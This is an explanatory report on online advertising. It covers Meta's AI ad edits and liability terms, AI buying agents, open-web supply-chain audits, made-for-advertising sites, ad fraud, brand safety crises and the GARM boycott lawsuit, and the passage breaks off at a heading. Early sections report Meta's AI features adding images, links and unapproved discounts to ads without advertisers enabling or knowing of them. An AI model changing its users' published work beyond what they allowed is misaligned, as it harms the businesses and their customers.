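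In a similar case in October, Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. According to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026), an account update had opted the company into a generative feature. The bookseller wrote on Threads that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad without its knowledge, and it turned off all of Meta's AI ad features.

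The digital agency Exverus said that Meta's AI had added links to ads, translated their text and turned brands' photos into new images and carousels, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. The agency took down live ads to remove the changes.

Advertisers who turn a feature off may still find it active. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen pointed out that Meta could take offers from a shop's website and put them in the shop's ads. If an advertiser turned promotions off in one ad and then copied it, the copy could still show the offers. Van der Hallen said advertisers can prevent this through a separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for managing product listings.

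An ad that shows a discount to the wrong people can lose an advertiser more money than one with an ugly picture. Suppose the shoe shop's website offers 20% off to newsletter subscribers, and Meta's software puts the offer in an ad for everyone. The shop normally has $45 left from a $100 sale before advertising. With the discount it has $25, so at an advertising cost of $40 it loses $15 on every sale. The discount probably also brings in more buyers, which would lead the bidding software to bid higher. The account would then show more sales while still meeting its target.

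All these reports come from advertisers who complained, so they can't show how often such errors happen. Nearly 10 million advertisers use the tools, so if one in 10,000 had a serious error, about 1,000 businesses would be affected, and the press would probably hear from a few of them. But the cases do show that generated changes have reached the public without the advertiser's knowledge, both for smaller businesses and for a large retailer with its own marketing staff.

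### Who answers for an AI edit?

The October complaints drew more attention because Meta was about to change its contract with businesses. Its revised Commercial Terms, due to take effect on 30 October, contained a new section on AI features. According to Adweek, which read the new terms, advertisers would be "solely responsible" for whatever these features created or changed, even if Meta had switched them on itself. The section also stated that the features could make mistakes and put "any and all risks" on the advertiser.

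This section relies mainly on Adweek's reading of Meta's terms. Rijo could not check the quotations against Meta's preview of the terms, which Meta has since taken down.

The earlier wording that Adweek quoted also made advertisers responsible for AI output, but it described the tools as ones they "may choose to use". *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this wording isn't in the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which don't mention AI. Meta told Adweek that it was moving its existing terms for generative AI ads into its main ad terms. The old wording probably came from those existing terms, but Meta's statement doesn't explain why the language about choice was removed.

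There is a reasonable case for making the advertiser responsible. REI knows how many handlebars its bikes have, and the shoe shop knows who is entitled to its discount, but Meta's software can only infer these facts. If Meta had to pay for every mistake, it would have to check millions of products it knows little about, and it might withdraw tools that small businesses find useful.

This argument depends on the advertiser having a chance to check. A shop that asks for a picture and approves it has had that chance, but Bookshop.org hadn't asked for an illustration and says it didn't know there was one. Meta decides whether a feature is on by default and how easy it is to find the setting to turn it off, so it is better placed to prevent such mistakes. Making the advertiser pay for them would give Meta less reason to ask first.

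The new terms never took effect. Meta first postponed them to 20 November, saying it wanted time to explain "what's changing and what's not", according to *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026). On 5 November it put the changes on hold indefinitely. A spokesperson said Meta would take its time to "get this right", according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

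The delay had more to do with news publishers' objections to another clause than with the AI edits. That clause would have let Meta crawl the websites of any business that uses its products, even one that never buys an ad. Courts in Norway and Brazil temporarily blocked the terms after media companies sued. The CMA (2026) opened an investigation on 30 October, and *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it covers Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions. The investigation concerns Meta's use of businesses' content, so it may not address responsibility for AI edits.

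Advertisers carry most of the risk under the existing terms too. The terms cap Meta's liability at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the shoe shop spent all of its $10,000 a month with Meta, the cap would be $120,000. Advertisers also agree to cover claims that other people bring against Meta over their ads. If an ad falsely called the boots waterproof and a customer sued Meta, the shop could have to pay. The revised terms would have made the shop's position clearer and somewhat worse.

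### Agents that plan and buy

The tools described so far work within a campaign that someone has set up on one platform. A buying agent sets up the campaign and can work with many sellers. Suppose the shoe shop gives an agent $5,000 to advertise boots to hikers. A purchase could go like this:

1. An employee describes the campaign in ordinary language and lists any sites to avoid.
2. The agent asks several sellers' systems what ad space they have and what it costs.
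3. It compares the replies and proposes a plan, such as $3,000 for a hiking magazine's website and $2,000 for a weather app.
4. The employee approves the plan, and the agent places the orders and sends the ads.
5. A seller's employee may also have to accept the order.
6. The agent reads the results and moves money between the sellers, or asks permission to.

The Ad Context Protocol and the rival standards from the IAB's technical arm give agents a common format for asking about ad space, placing an order and reading the results. Sellers' systems all work differently, and the common format saves developers from having to write a new connection for each one.

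A person can approve the plan in step 4, the individual orders, the ads, or any later change above a certain amount. At $10 per thousand impressions, a single $5,000 approval commits the shop to 500,000 impressions. The employee has agreed to the sellers and the total, but software still decides who sees most of the ads. If the agent may also move the money later without asking, the employee hasn't agreed to how it is divided among the sellers.

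Buying agents that use language models can also state a price that no seller offered. Bidding software can misjudge an impression's value, but it doesn't make this mistake because it gets prices from a real auction. The IAB's new field for the source of a price lets an ordinary program reject any order whose price didn't come from a seller, without judging whether the number looks plausible.

A spending limit is the other obvious precaution. Hutchinson mentions reports of AI tools that generated hundreds of videos at a user's expense and made questionable cryptocurrency trades. These tools weren't buying ads, but an agent with an advertising budget could make similar mistakes.

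Little money seems to pass through buying agents so far, since in April 2026 the IAB still described them as being in early tests. Launches of standards and products are better evidence of what companies expect than of how much anyone spends this way.

### Fourteen agents instead of one

Meta engineers Plawan Rath, Akhil Jindal and Ashwini Verma have described what it took to make one of the company's internal AI agents reliable. They wrote that it worked in demonstrations but began to hallucinate, or make things up, in production. They thought this happened because the agent had access to everything it needed at once.

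They replaced it with 14 narrow agents that work in isolation. A program of about 1,300 lines assigns each piece of work by fixed rules, so the same request always goes to the same agent. Only one of the seven steps in the process now uses a language model's reasoning. About two thirds of the system's changes go through without significant human edits, but Rijo points out that people still have to correct roughly a third.

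Using the model in fewer steps helps because each step it handles adds a chance of error. If a model gets each of seven steps right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right 0.98^7, or 87%, of the time. If ordinary code handles six of the steps without error, the whole process succeeds 98% of the time. But fixed rules handle only the cases their programmers thought of.

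A buying agent could follow the same design. The language model would interpret the employee's description of the campaign, and ordinary code would check the budget, the list of banned sites and the source of each price. The shop would still need someone to review the plan, because code can confirm that an order costs less than $3,000 but not that a hiking magazine is a good place to advertise boots.

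Rijo contrasts the engineers' caution with the proposed terms, under which advertisers would be responsible for mistakes made by Meta's ad tools. The engineers could inspect their agent's work, find where it failed and rebuild the agent. An advertiser that finds a second set of handlebars in its ad can switch the feature off but can't change how it works.

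## Audits of the open web: where the money goes

On the open web, an advertiser's money passes through several companies before it reaches a newspaper or an app. Each company knows what it received and what it paid out, but the advertiser usually sees only its own bill. Auditors can trace the money by comparing the companies' records, and advertisers' trade bodies in Britain and the US have commissioned several such audits.

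### Matching the records

Suppose the shoe shop's buying tool wins a slot on a newspaper's page. The auditor looks for the same impression in three sets of records:

| Whose record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Buying tool | Paid 1.00 cent for the slot |
| Newspaper's selling tool | Received 0.85 cents |
| Newspaper | Received 0.75 cents |

The selling tool's fee was 0.10 cents. The other 0.15 cents went missing between the buying tool and the selling tool, and no entry in either log accounts for it. The industry calls this gap the "unknown delta".

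The method requires logs with one line per impression. If the selling tool's records show only a total, such as 50,000 impressions sold on Tuesday for $400, the auditor can't tell which of them the shop bought. Cross-Kovoor (2023) reports in *Programmatic Advertising's "Unknown Delta" Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study* that many companies in the first British audit supplied only such totals or withheld data because they weren't sure what they could legally share.

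Even complete logs can be hard to match. ISBA (2020), the British advertisers' trade body, lists some of the formats its auditors had to reconcile. One company wrote a date as "11.01.20", which could mean January or November, while another recorded dates as milliseconds since 1970. Some prices were in pounds and others in dollars. One format recorded prices only in whole pennies, although a single impression often costs less than a penny. Getting the data was also hard, since as many as four parties had to approve the release of one data set.

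### Untraced money in Britain

For that audit, the accounting firm PwC traced ads from 15 large advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, to 12 publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph. It found 267 million impressions between January and March 2020 but could match only 31 million of them, or 12%. For those, each pound went to:

| Recipient | Share of £1 |
|---|---|
| Publisher | 51p |
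| Untraced | 15p |
| Ad serving, checking and data for the advertiser | 10p |
| Buying tool | 8p |
| Selling tool | 8p |
| Agency | 7p |
| Other technology for the publisher | 1p |

The untraced share ranged from 0% to 86% on individual routes. ISBA suggested several possible causes, including gaps in the data, hidden fees, currency conversion and technology companies reselling ad space to one another. Cross-Kovoor notes that the missing 15% did not necessarily go to a bad actor, although some people had concluded that it did.

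A second audit, of ads from autumn 2022, matched 58% of impressions. The untraced share fell to 3%, and the publishers' share rose to 65%. (ISBA also says the publishers' share rose by 8%, presumably using a different comparison.) Between the two audits, the industry had agreed on a list of data that companies should supply and a standard letter giving auditors permission to use it.

Better records probably explain much of the fall in untraced money. O'Brien writes in *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* that one company needed five attempts to deliver the correct data. Without PwC's persistence, the untraced share would still have been in double figures.

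A US audit supports this explanation. The Association of National Advertisers' (ANA) *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) divided its participants between two companies that matched records in different ways. One company's data had no untraced money, and the other's had 17%. The ANA concluded that the gap came from missing data, not missing money. This conclusion is convincing for impressions with complete records, but the study can't rule out hidden fees at companies that didn't supply their logs.

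### Following $1 to the screen

The ANA's audit covered $123 million that 21 advertisers spent between September 2022 and January 2023. It followed the money to the seller and then checked what the advertiser got for it. An impression passed if it met four conditions:

- Software could measure whether the ad was visible.
- At least half of the ad was on screen for one second, or two seconds for video.
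- The measuring company found no sign of fraud.
- The site was not built mainly to carry ads.

Only 36 cents of each dollar bought impressions that passed. The ANA now repeats the exercise every quarter, and the share had risen to 45.1 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026):

| | Cents |
|---|---|
| Enters the buying tool | 100.0 |
| Fees for buying tools, data and selling tools | −27.2 |
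| Reaches the seller | 72.8 |
| Ads that weren't visible for long enough | −10.1 |
| Fraud and other invalid traffic | −0.1 |
| Ads that software couldn't measure, or on sites built for ads | −17.5 |
| Buys impressions that pass | 45.1 |

Sellers receive slightly more for impressions that fail (27.7 cents) than intermediaries take in fees. The table leaves out agency fees. If an agency first took 7%, as in the British audit, about 42 cents would be left.

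The ANA's 2023 report described the final figure as the share that reaches the consumer, which is only roughly true. Half an ad can be on screen for a second without anyone looking at it, and people may well have seen some of the ads that software couldn't measure.

The share fell from 43.9% in 2024 to 36.3% at the end of 2025, then recovered to 43.3% in early 2026, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). The number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 during that recovery, so new participants may account for some of it. The mix of ads has also changed. Streaming television, where measurement is harder, now makes up 41.6% of the spending.

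Small changes between quarters mean little. For early 2026, the ANA put fees at 25.9% overall, but at 27.1% for the better-performing half of advertisers and 29.5% for the other half. These can't all be the same kind of average, because the overall figure would then have to lie between the figures for the two halves.

### Sites built for ads

A made-for-advertising site pays to attract visitors, usually through sensational links on social media or at the bottom of other sites' articles. It might pay 3 cents for one visitor, then show that person 30 ads over a long slide show. If each ad earns 0.2 cents, the site takes in 6 cents and makes a profit of 3 cents.

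In the 2023 audit, these sites received 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. They score well on the usual measures of quality. Their ads are easy to measure and often visible, their visitors are mostly real people, and their articles are usually inoffensive. Impressions there also cost 25% less than elsewhere. The ANA notes that this combination makes the sites attractive to bidding algorithms.

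Suppose the shoe shop tells its software to buy visible impressions as cheaply as possible:

| | News site | Site built for ads |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 impressions | $4 | $3 |
| Share visible | 70% | 85% |
| Cost per 1,000 visible impressions | $5.71 | $3.53 |
| Sales per 100,000 impressions | 10 | 5 |
| Cost per sale | $40 | $60 |

The software would choose the site built for ads, although each sale there costs 50% more. This example uses invented prices and sales but real ratios. The research company Jounce Media estimates that ads on such sites are at least 50% less likely to be credited with a sale than the average ad online.

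Advertisers had asked for roughly this. In an ANA survey, members rated visibility, avoiding fraud, reach and low prices as more important than sales or return on spending. A sales goal would help the shop, because the software could learn that these sites sell few boots. But if the platform credits any ad that a buyer saw, a site that shows each visitor 30 ads has many chances to be credited with a sale that would have happened anyway.

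Checking the sites by hand doesn't always help either. Jounce found that many of them remove ads when someone types in the address directly, but fill the page with them when a visitor arrives through a paid link. A media buyer who looks up one of these sites may therefore see a fairly normal page.

Visibility is an even worse goal on streaming television. ANA (2026) reports that the measured visibility of identical ad space ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the measurement setup. Software that maximized measured visibility could choose ad space for its measurement setup instead of its audience.

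### Fraud, and why estimates of it differ

Invalid traffic is the industry's term for impressions without a legitimate audience. It includes impressions generated by harmless programs that index web pages, and by bots and hijacked devices that criminals use to collect advertising money.

Bots can meet an advertiser's goal better than people do. If one in 100 people clicks on the shop's ad and a bot clicks one time in ten, software that optimizes for clicks will value the bot's impression ten times as highly. It will also count the bot's clicks as evidence that the site is a good place to advertise. Bots can also keep an ad on screen for the required second. A sales goal is harder for bots to meet because somebody has to pay for the boots.

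In the 2023 audit, invalid traffic accounted for 0.78% of impressions and 0.69% of spending. The Media Rating Council, which accredits measurement companies, told the ANA that large advertisers and publishers typically see 1% to 3%. By the second quarter of 2026, the ANA's figure had fallen to 0.1% of spending.

Other estimates can be far higher because they measure at a different point. Publishers, selling tools and buying tools all filter out invalid traffic, and advertisers can add a filter of their own before bidding. Suppose 1,000 impressions are on offer, 200 of them to bots, and each of four filters removes 60% of the bots that reach it:

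| Where the company measures | Bots left | Share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any filter | 200 | 20% |
| After one filter | 80 | 9% |
| After two | 32 | 4% |
| After three | 13 | 1.6% |
| After all four | 5 | 0.6% |

One company could honestly report 20% and another 0.6%. Companies that sell fraud detection have a reason to publicize the higher number, but an advertiser needs the lower one to know how much it paid for bots. Even the lower number is a minimum, because bots that evade every detector are counted as people.

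### What advertisers changed

The clearest change after the 2023 audit was the drop in the share of spending that went to sites built for ads. Before the ANA published its first results that June, only 8% of the companies in its survey tracked their spending on these sites. ANA (2025) reports that the sites' median share had fallen to 0.8% by mid-2025, compared with 15% earlier. The 15% was an average, so the comparison probably exaggerates the decline somewhat. Some advertisers in the most exposed quarter still spent as much as 28.7% on these sites.

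The share was 1.1% in early 2026. The ANA warns about a growing category of sites filled with "AI slop", or low-quality generated content. The original audit used a list of 4,500 known sites, and a new site isn't counted until somebody adds it to such a list. Generated articles make new sites cheaper to produce, so the lists could fall behind.

Some advertisers also shortened their lists of sites. In the 2023 audit, ads from the average participant ran on 44,000 sites and apps, but 3,000 of them supplied 86% of the impressions. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut its list from 400,000 sites a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, with no loss of performance. After repeated problems with questionable placements, General Motors found in 2018 that its ads were running on more than 800,000 sites. It tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites and saw no harm to its results.

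These cases show that the advertisers didn't need most of the sites, but they don't show that the advertisers had been wasting much money on them. At General Motors, 28,000 sites already accounted for 99% of impressions, so the other 772,000 or more shared the remaining 1%.

It isn't clear that lists have become shorter across the industry. In early 2026, the better-performing half of the ANA's participants used about 33,000 sites and apps, and the other half about 67,000. The midpoint of 50,000 is higher than the 2023 figure, although the participants are different. The ANA sees shorter lists as one reason for the better half's results. But it defines that half by the share of spending that goes to impressions that pass, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a short list from that of a more careful marketing team.

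The effect on prices is also uncertain. In early 2026, the better half paid less per thousand impressions ($5.45, against $7.40), and the ANA concluded that better quality lowers costs. One quarter later, the better half paid more ($7.90, against $6.55), though it still paid less per thousand impressions that passed ($11.94, against $13.80). An advertiser that judged its software only by the price of an impression would have preferred the worse result that quarter.

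Advertisers also moved money into private deals, in which a publisher offers its space only to invited buyers. These deals rose from 64.5% of the audited spending to 87.8% in one quarter of 2025, but fell to about 62% by early 2026, after many new advertisers had joined. Private deals cost more and don't guarantee quality. In 2023, sites built for ads received 14% of the money in private deals, compared with 19% in open auctions.

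Advertisers with access to logs can make more detailed corrections. The ANA reports that Kimberly-Clark, which makes Kleenex and Huggies, used impression-level data to get 45.7% more passing impressions per dollar. The price it paid per impression, passing or not, fell by 20.1%, which alone would have bought 25% more impressions per dollar. The rest of the gain came from a larger share of impressions passing. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of the price drop came from better buying and how much from a cheaper market. Fiducia, the ANA's partner, has an interest in such results because it provides the technology for matching logs.

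### Whom the audits miss

All the advertisers volunteered, and most were large. Sixty-seven companies wanted to join the ANA's 2023 audit, but 46 of them couldn't overcome the legal and other obstacles to getting their data. Amazon, Yahoo and The Trade Desk, which run leading buying tools, didn't take part. The Drum (2023) noted that less scrupulous companies were unlikely to volunteer for the second British audit.

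The British audits also followed money only to well-known publishers. In 2020, 19% of the participants' impressions appeared on those publishers' sites, while the average advertiser's ads ran on more than 40,000 sites. PwC expected the rest of the market to look worse. The ANA nevertheless applied its own findings to the whole open web and estimated that advertisers could use $22 billion a year more productively. That estimate is very rough, because the spending the ANA audited was about 0.14% of the $88 billion market.

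A small advertiser such as the shoe shop has little chance of running an audit like this. It would need contracts that give it access to logs and someone who could match millions of records, and the audit could easily cost more than it saved.

The biggest omission from these audits is search and social media platforms. The open web received about 17% of the world's digital advertising money in 2022. When the shop advertises on Facebook, Meta runs the buying tool, the auction and the site. No other company has a record of what each impression cost, so an auditor would have nothing to compare with Meta's figures.

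## Case reports: brand safety crises since 2017

An impression can pass every test in those audits and still embarrass the advertiser, for example if the ad appears beside a video praising a terrorist group. Brand safety means keeping ads away from content the advertiser doesn't want to fund or appear beside. Most evidence of brand safety failures comes from journalists and researchers who went looking for bad placements.

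### YouTube in 2017

On 9 February 2017, The Times reported that ads for well-known companies were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. *Brands accused of funding terror groups through online ads* (Oakes, 2017) repeats one of its examples, a Mercedes ad beside a pro-Islamic State video with more than 115,000 views. At the newspaper's figure of $7.60 per 1,000 views, the video would have earned about $870 if every view carried an ad. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cutting ties with YouTube* describes an ad for Sandals holidays under an al-Shabab militant's call for jihad, and a neo-Nazi video paired with an appeal for hospice volunteers.

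The Times also reported that agencies had a reason to favor automated buying. Insiders said agencies' in-house trading desks could add large mark-ups that clients didn't know about. In one source's example, a client pays $50 million for ad space that costs the agency $30 million, so the agency keeps 40% of the client's money however poor the placements are.

The larger withdrawals came in March, after The Times found government ads beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. On 17 March the British government suspended its YouTube advertising and called Google to a meeting at the Cabinet Office. Fortune (2017) reports that the Guardian newspaper and the retailers Sainsbury's and Argos also withdrew their ads. According to the trade journalist Degun, Google replied that it had strict guidelines and that they worked in the vast majority of cases.

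The same day, the agency Havas stopped buying from Google and YouTube for all its UK clients. The Drum's *Havas Group UK halts YouTube and Google display ads* (2017) calls Havas the first major global agency network to do so, and reports that YouTube had given Havas's UK chief no reassurance or change of policy. IBTimes UK's *Havas says move to withdraw ad spending from Google and Youtube* adds that the company limited the freeze to Britain.

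On 21 March Google announced stricter rules on hateful content and a safer default setting for ads. It also promised more staff to review videos, and tools for excluding sites and channels from all of an advertiser's campaigns at once. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson still withdrew within days, and *Google's YouTube battle with big brands* (Cluley, 2017) also lists Starbucks, Pepsi and Walmart among the companies that left.

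The sums that reached extremists were probably small. The Christian Science Monitor cites an estimate of £250,000, or $318,000. Even if extremists earned all of it in one year, it would equal about 0.004% of Google's 2016 revenue from Britain, which was about $7.8 billion. Fortune notes that newspapers compete with Google for advertising, so they had a commercial interest in the story. But the placements were real, and advertisers objected to giving terrorists any amount.

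Video makers bore much of the cost of Google's response. Its software removed ads from many videos it judged unsuitable for most advertisers, and makers who disagreed had to request a human review. In April 2017, YouTube stopped placing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. In January 2018, it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Nearly all the makers affected by this change had done nothing wrong, but most lost little money. YouTube said that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

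Google's advertising revenue kept growing in 2017, rising 19% from a year earlier in the first quarter, 18% in the second and 21% in the third. However, a real loss might not show up in these totals. One analyst estimated at the time that the boycott could cost Google $750 million that year, less than 1% of its 2017 advertising revenue. Google later disclosed that YouTube's ad revenue rose from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018, so any damage was temporary.

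### Why nobody chose the videos

An advertiser who wanted to reach hikers used to buy a page in a hiking magazine. Someone at the company or its agency chose the magazine and knew roughly what it printed. Automated buying instead lets advertisers pay to reach hikers wherever they are online.

Suppose the shoe shop asks to reach people who recently searched for hiking boots. One of them reads a newspaper at breakfast and watches an extremist video at lunch. The software bases its bids on the person, so it may bid for both impressions, even though nobody at the shop, the agency or Google picked the video. The second impression may be cheaper if some rivals have excluded that video.

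The software also had no reason to avoid the video. If its goal is sales, the content around an ad matters only when it changes the predicted chance of a sale. The advertiser wouldn't want to fund a terrorist even if the ad sold boots, but the goal doesn't include that preference.

Adding a brand safety preference is harder than adding a cost target, because a cheap sale can make up for an expensive one, but a thousand good placements don't make up for one beside a terrorist's video. A newspaper can run a story with a screenshot of a single bad placement, and a campaign with 10 million impressions still has 1,000 bad placements if 99.99% are acceptable.

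### Later boycotts

In February 2019, a video maker showed that people were leaving sexual comments on ordinary videos of children, and that YouTube's recommendations led viewers from one such video to the next. Software that checked only the videos could easily have approved them for ads, because the problem was in the comments. Nestlé, Disney and AT&T suspended their ads. AT&T had returned to YouTube only the month before, after almost two years away. Google said advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in the previous 60 days. It deleted hundreds of accounts and turned off comments on most videos featuring children. YouTube's ad revenue grew by 36% that year.

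Civil rights groups asked advertisers not to buy ads on Facebook in July 2020. They objected to Facebook's handling of hate speech, including a post by President Trump about protesters. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever and Coca-Cola. Facebook began labeling posts that broke its rules but that it left up because they were newsworthy. It also agreed to an outside audit of its brand safety controls, but didn't meet most of the organizers' demands. Its third-quarter ad revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and the largest 100 supplied only 16% of its revenue. Some companies that joined may also have wanted to save money during the pandemic.

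Twitter was more vulnerable because it depended more on large brands. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, cut its staff heavily and later renamed it X. In a lawsuit, X alleged that at least 18 members of an industry brand safety group stopped advertising in the last two months of 2022, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Musk said in July 2023 that ad revenue had fallen by about half.

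A second wave of withdrawals followed in November 2023, when the campaign group Media Matters published examples of ads for Apple, IBM and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts. X replied that Media Matters had manipulated its feed to produce the pairings and that almost no other users had seen them. X sued the group, and MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* described the case as ongoing in 2026. Both sides' factual claims could be true, because an account that follows extremists can show that X's software would place an Apple ad beside their posts, but not how often ordinary users saw one there.

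### How software decides what is safe

Advertisers can use an exclusion list of sites, apps or channels where their ads must not run. They can also block words, or pay a verification firm to judge individual pages. The two best-known verification firms are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). A typical check works like this:

1. The shoe shop chooses categories to avoid, such as violence, and how cautious to be about each.
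2. The verification firm's software visits pages in advance. It reads the text, sometimes with the images or sound, and scores each page in each category.
3. When a page offers an ad slot, the shop's buying tool looks up the site on the exclusion list and the page's score. If either rules the page out, it doesn't bid.
4. If a bid wins anyway, code inside the ad can check the page again as it loads and show a blank space in place of the ad.

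If unacceptable pages are rare, even accurate software blocks more acceptable pages than unacceptable ones. Suppose the shop would want to avoid 1,000 out of one million pages. A moderate setting catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. A strict setting catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable pages blocked | 950 | 990 |
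| Unacceptable pages missed | 50 | 10 |
| Acceptable pages blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |

The strict setting wrongly blocks about 750 more pages for each extra bad page it catches. The shop may still prefer it, because a scandal would hurt the shop, while publishers lose the revenue from the blocked pages.

### Ads that the checkers passed

Adalytics, a small research firm that examines where ads appear, published a series of reports from 2023 to 2025 on failures of these protections. In November 2023 it reported that Google search ads had appeared on partner sites that use Google's search box, including pornographic sites and Iranian sites under US sanctions. Google called the claims wildly exaggerated, but for a few months it let all advertisers opt out of the partner sites, including those using Performance Max, who previously couldn't.

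In August 2024, Adalytics published examples of major brands' ads on pages with racist slurs or explicit sexual content. The pages carried code from DoubleVerify or IAS, and many were written by users of fan sites. DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had searched for offensive pages and left out context, such as the settings advertisers had chosen. An advertiser can, for instance, exempt a trusted site from page-by-page checks.

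The most serious report came in February 2025, when Adalytics found ads for large companies and US government agencies on an image-sharing site that had hosted child sexual abuse material. Google said it had closed the accounts involved, and Amazon said it regretted the placements and had blocked the site. Two US senators wrote to both companies and to the verification firms asking for explanations. DoubleVerify later sued Adalytics for defamation over a different report, on ads shown to bots.

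These reports show that a page can carry a verification firm's code and still be unacceptable. They can't show how often the checks fail, because Adalytics was looking for failures, as DoubleVerify complained. The price of verification also limits how much checking advertisers can expect. DoubleVerify has charged about 7 cents per 1,000 impressions on average. At that price, a reviewer earning $20 an hour would have to check more than 285,000 impressions an hour to cover their wages, so software has to do nearly all the checking.

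### What caution costs the news

News publishers lose more from this caution than most sites, because the news is full of words that advertisers block. A list that includes "shooting" may keep ads off a report on a murder, a review that mentions a film's shooting schedule, and an article about a footballer's shooting. Such lists can also keep ads off a newspaper's investigation of a terrorist group as well as the group's own propaganda.

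In early 2020 many advertisers kept their ads off pages containing the word "coronavirus" as it came to dominate the news. Newsworks, which promotes British newspapers to advertisers, estimated that this would cost publishers £50 million over three months. An earlier study by an economist at the University of Baltimore and the security firm CHEQ put US publishers' losses from overly cautious blocking at $2.8 billion in 2019. Newsworks represents the affected publishers and CHEQ sold an alternative to blocking by keyword, so both had an interest in high estimates. The actual losses could be smaller, since an ad kept off one story may run on another page of the same newspaper.

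An advertiser who asks only for safe content may end up moving money from newspapers to sites built for ads, because the articles on those sites are usually inoffensive.

### Advertisers on misinformation sites

Journalists find cases one at a time, but Ahmad, Sen and colleagues measured exposure across 5,485 sites in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024). They combined advertising records from 2019 to 2021, covering 42,595 advertisers, with ratings of news sites. They classed 1,276 of the sites as publishing misinformation.

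For the 100 most active advertisers in each year, they also had weekly records:

| In a given week | Share that appeared on a misinformation site |
|---|---|
| Advertisers using automated ad platforms | 79.8% |
| Advertisers not using them | 7.74% |

Part of the tenfold gap may arise because companies that use these platforms also advertise more or sell different things. Ahmad and colleagues still found a substantial link after accounting for industry and changes over time. Automation is also a plausible explanation. If only one site in 1,000 carried misinformation, ads that ran on 44,000 sites, the average in the ANA's 2023 audit, would appear on 44 misinformation sites.

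The measure records whether an advertiser appeared, not how much it spent, so 79.8% doesn't mean most advertisers gave these sites much money.

Ahmad and colleagues also surveyed 442 executives and managers. Respondents guessed that 64% of companies had ads on misinformation sites, but only 20% thought their own company had advertised there recently. Most asked the researchers to check. Among their companies that appeared in the advertising data, about 81% had run ads on such sites. The people who asked may have differed from those who didn't, and the survey reached alumni of executive courses, many of whom probably didn't manage advertising. But the gap is so large that many of these companies almost certainly didn't know where their ads were running.

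In a separate experiment, 4,039 people chose a $25 gift card from one of six companies. Some then learned that their chosen company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites, which raised the share who switched to another card by 13 percentage points, from 4% in the control group. The increase was still 10 points when people also learned that ad platforms had a large role in the placements, so blaming the software may not protect an advertiser much. A choice between free gift cards is weaker evidence of what people do in a shop months later.

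### When advertisers act together

Google finds it harder to refuse a request for better controls when many advertisers make the same one. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In September 2020, shortly after the Facebook boycott, the large platforms agreed to work with GARM on shared definitions of harmful content.

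Opponents saw this as a cartel. In July 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organizing companies to cut off money to platforms and news outlets it disliked. X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August, alleging an illegal boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. The WFA closed GARM within days but maintained that the group's standards had always been voluntary.

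The law treats a decision by one buyer differently from an agreement among competing buyers. If Mars alone decides that X is a bad place to advertise chocolate, X has no claim. X argues that Mars, Nestlé and the others agreed to withhold their money until X adopted their standards, which would replace competition between buyers with collective pressure. The advertisers reply that each of them decided for itself and that X's complaint didn't identify who had agreed to what, or when.

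GARM's messages contain evidence for both accounts. PPC Land reports that, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, GARM's leader quoted the film *Fight Club* to warn participants to keep quiet. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, an opinion piece hostile to X, cites one of X's own exhibits, in which the same man told an advertiser that such decisions were up to each member.

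In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit without deciding whether the companies had agreed to boycott it. She ruled that even if they had, X hadn't suffered the kind of harm antitrust law covers. X didn't allege that the boycott was meant to help a rival platform take over the market, or that the advertisers had tried to stop other companies from buying ads on X.

X appealed the ruling. *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026) argues that when members of a trade association jointly press a trading partner for better terms, the harm falls directly on that partner, whether or not its competitors are involved. The American Antitrust Institute also faults the judge's reasoning but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. The US Justice Department backed X in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push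 To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

X and the WFA had settled by then. Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that the WFA said it would not revive GARM or create anything similar. The case against the advertisers continued. Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports that in November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had simply lost customers to competitors.

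### The FTC's limits on agencies

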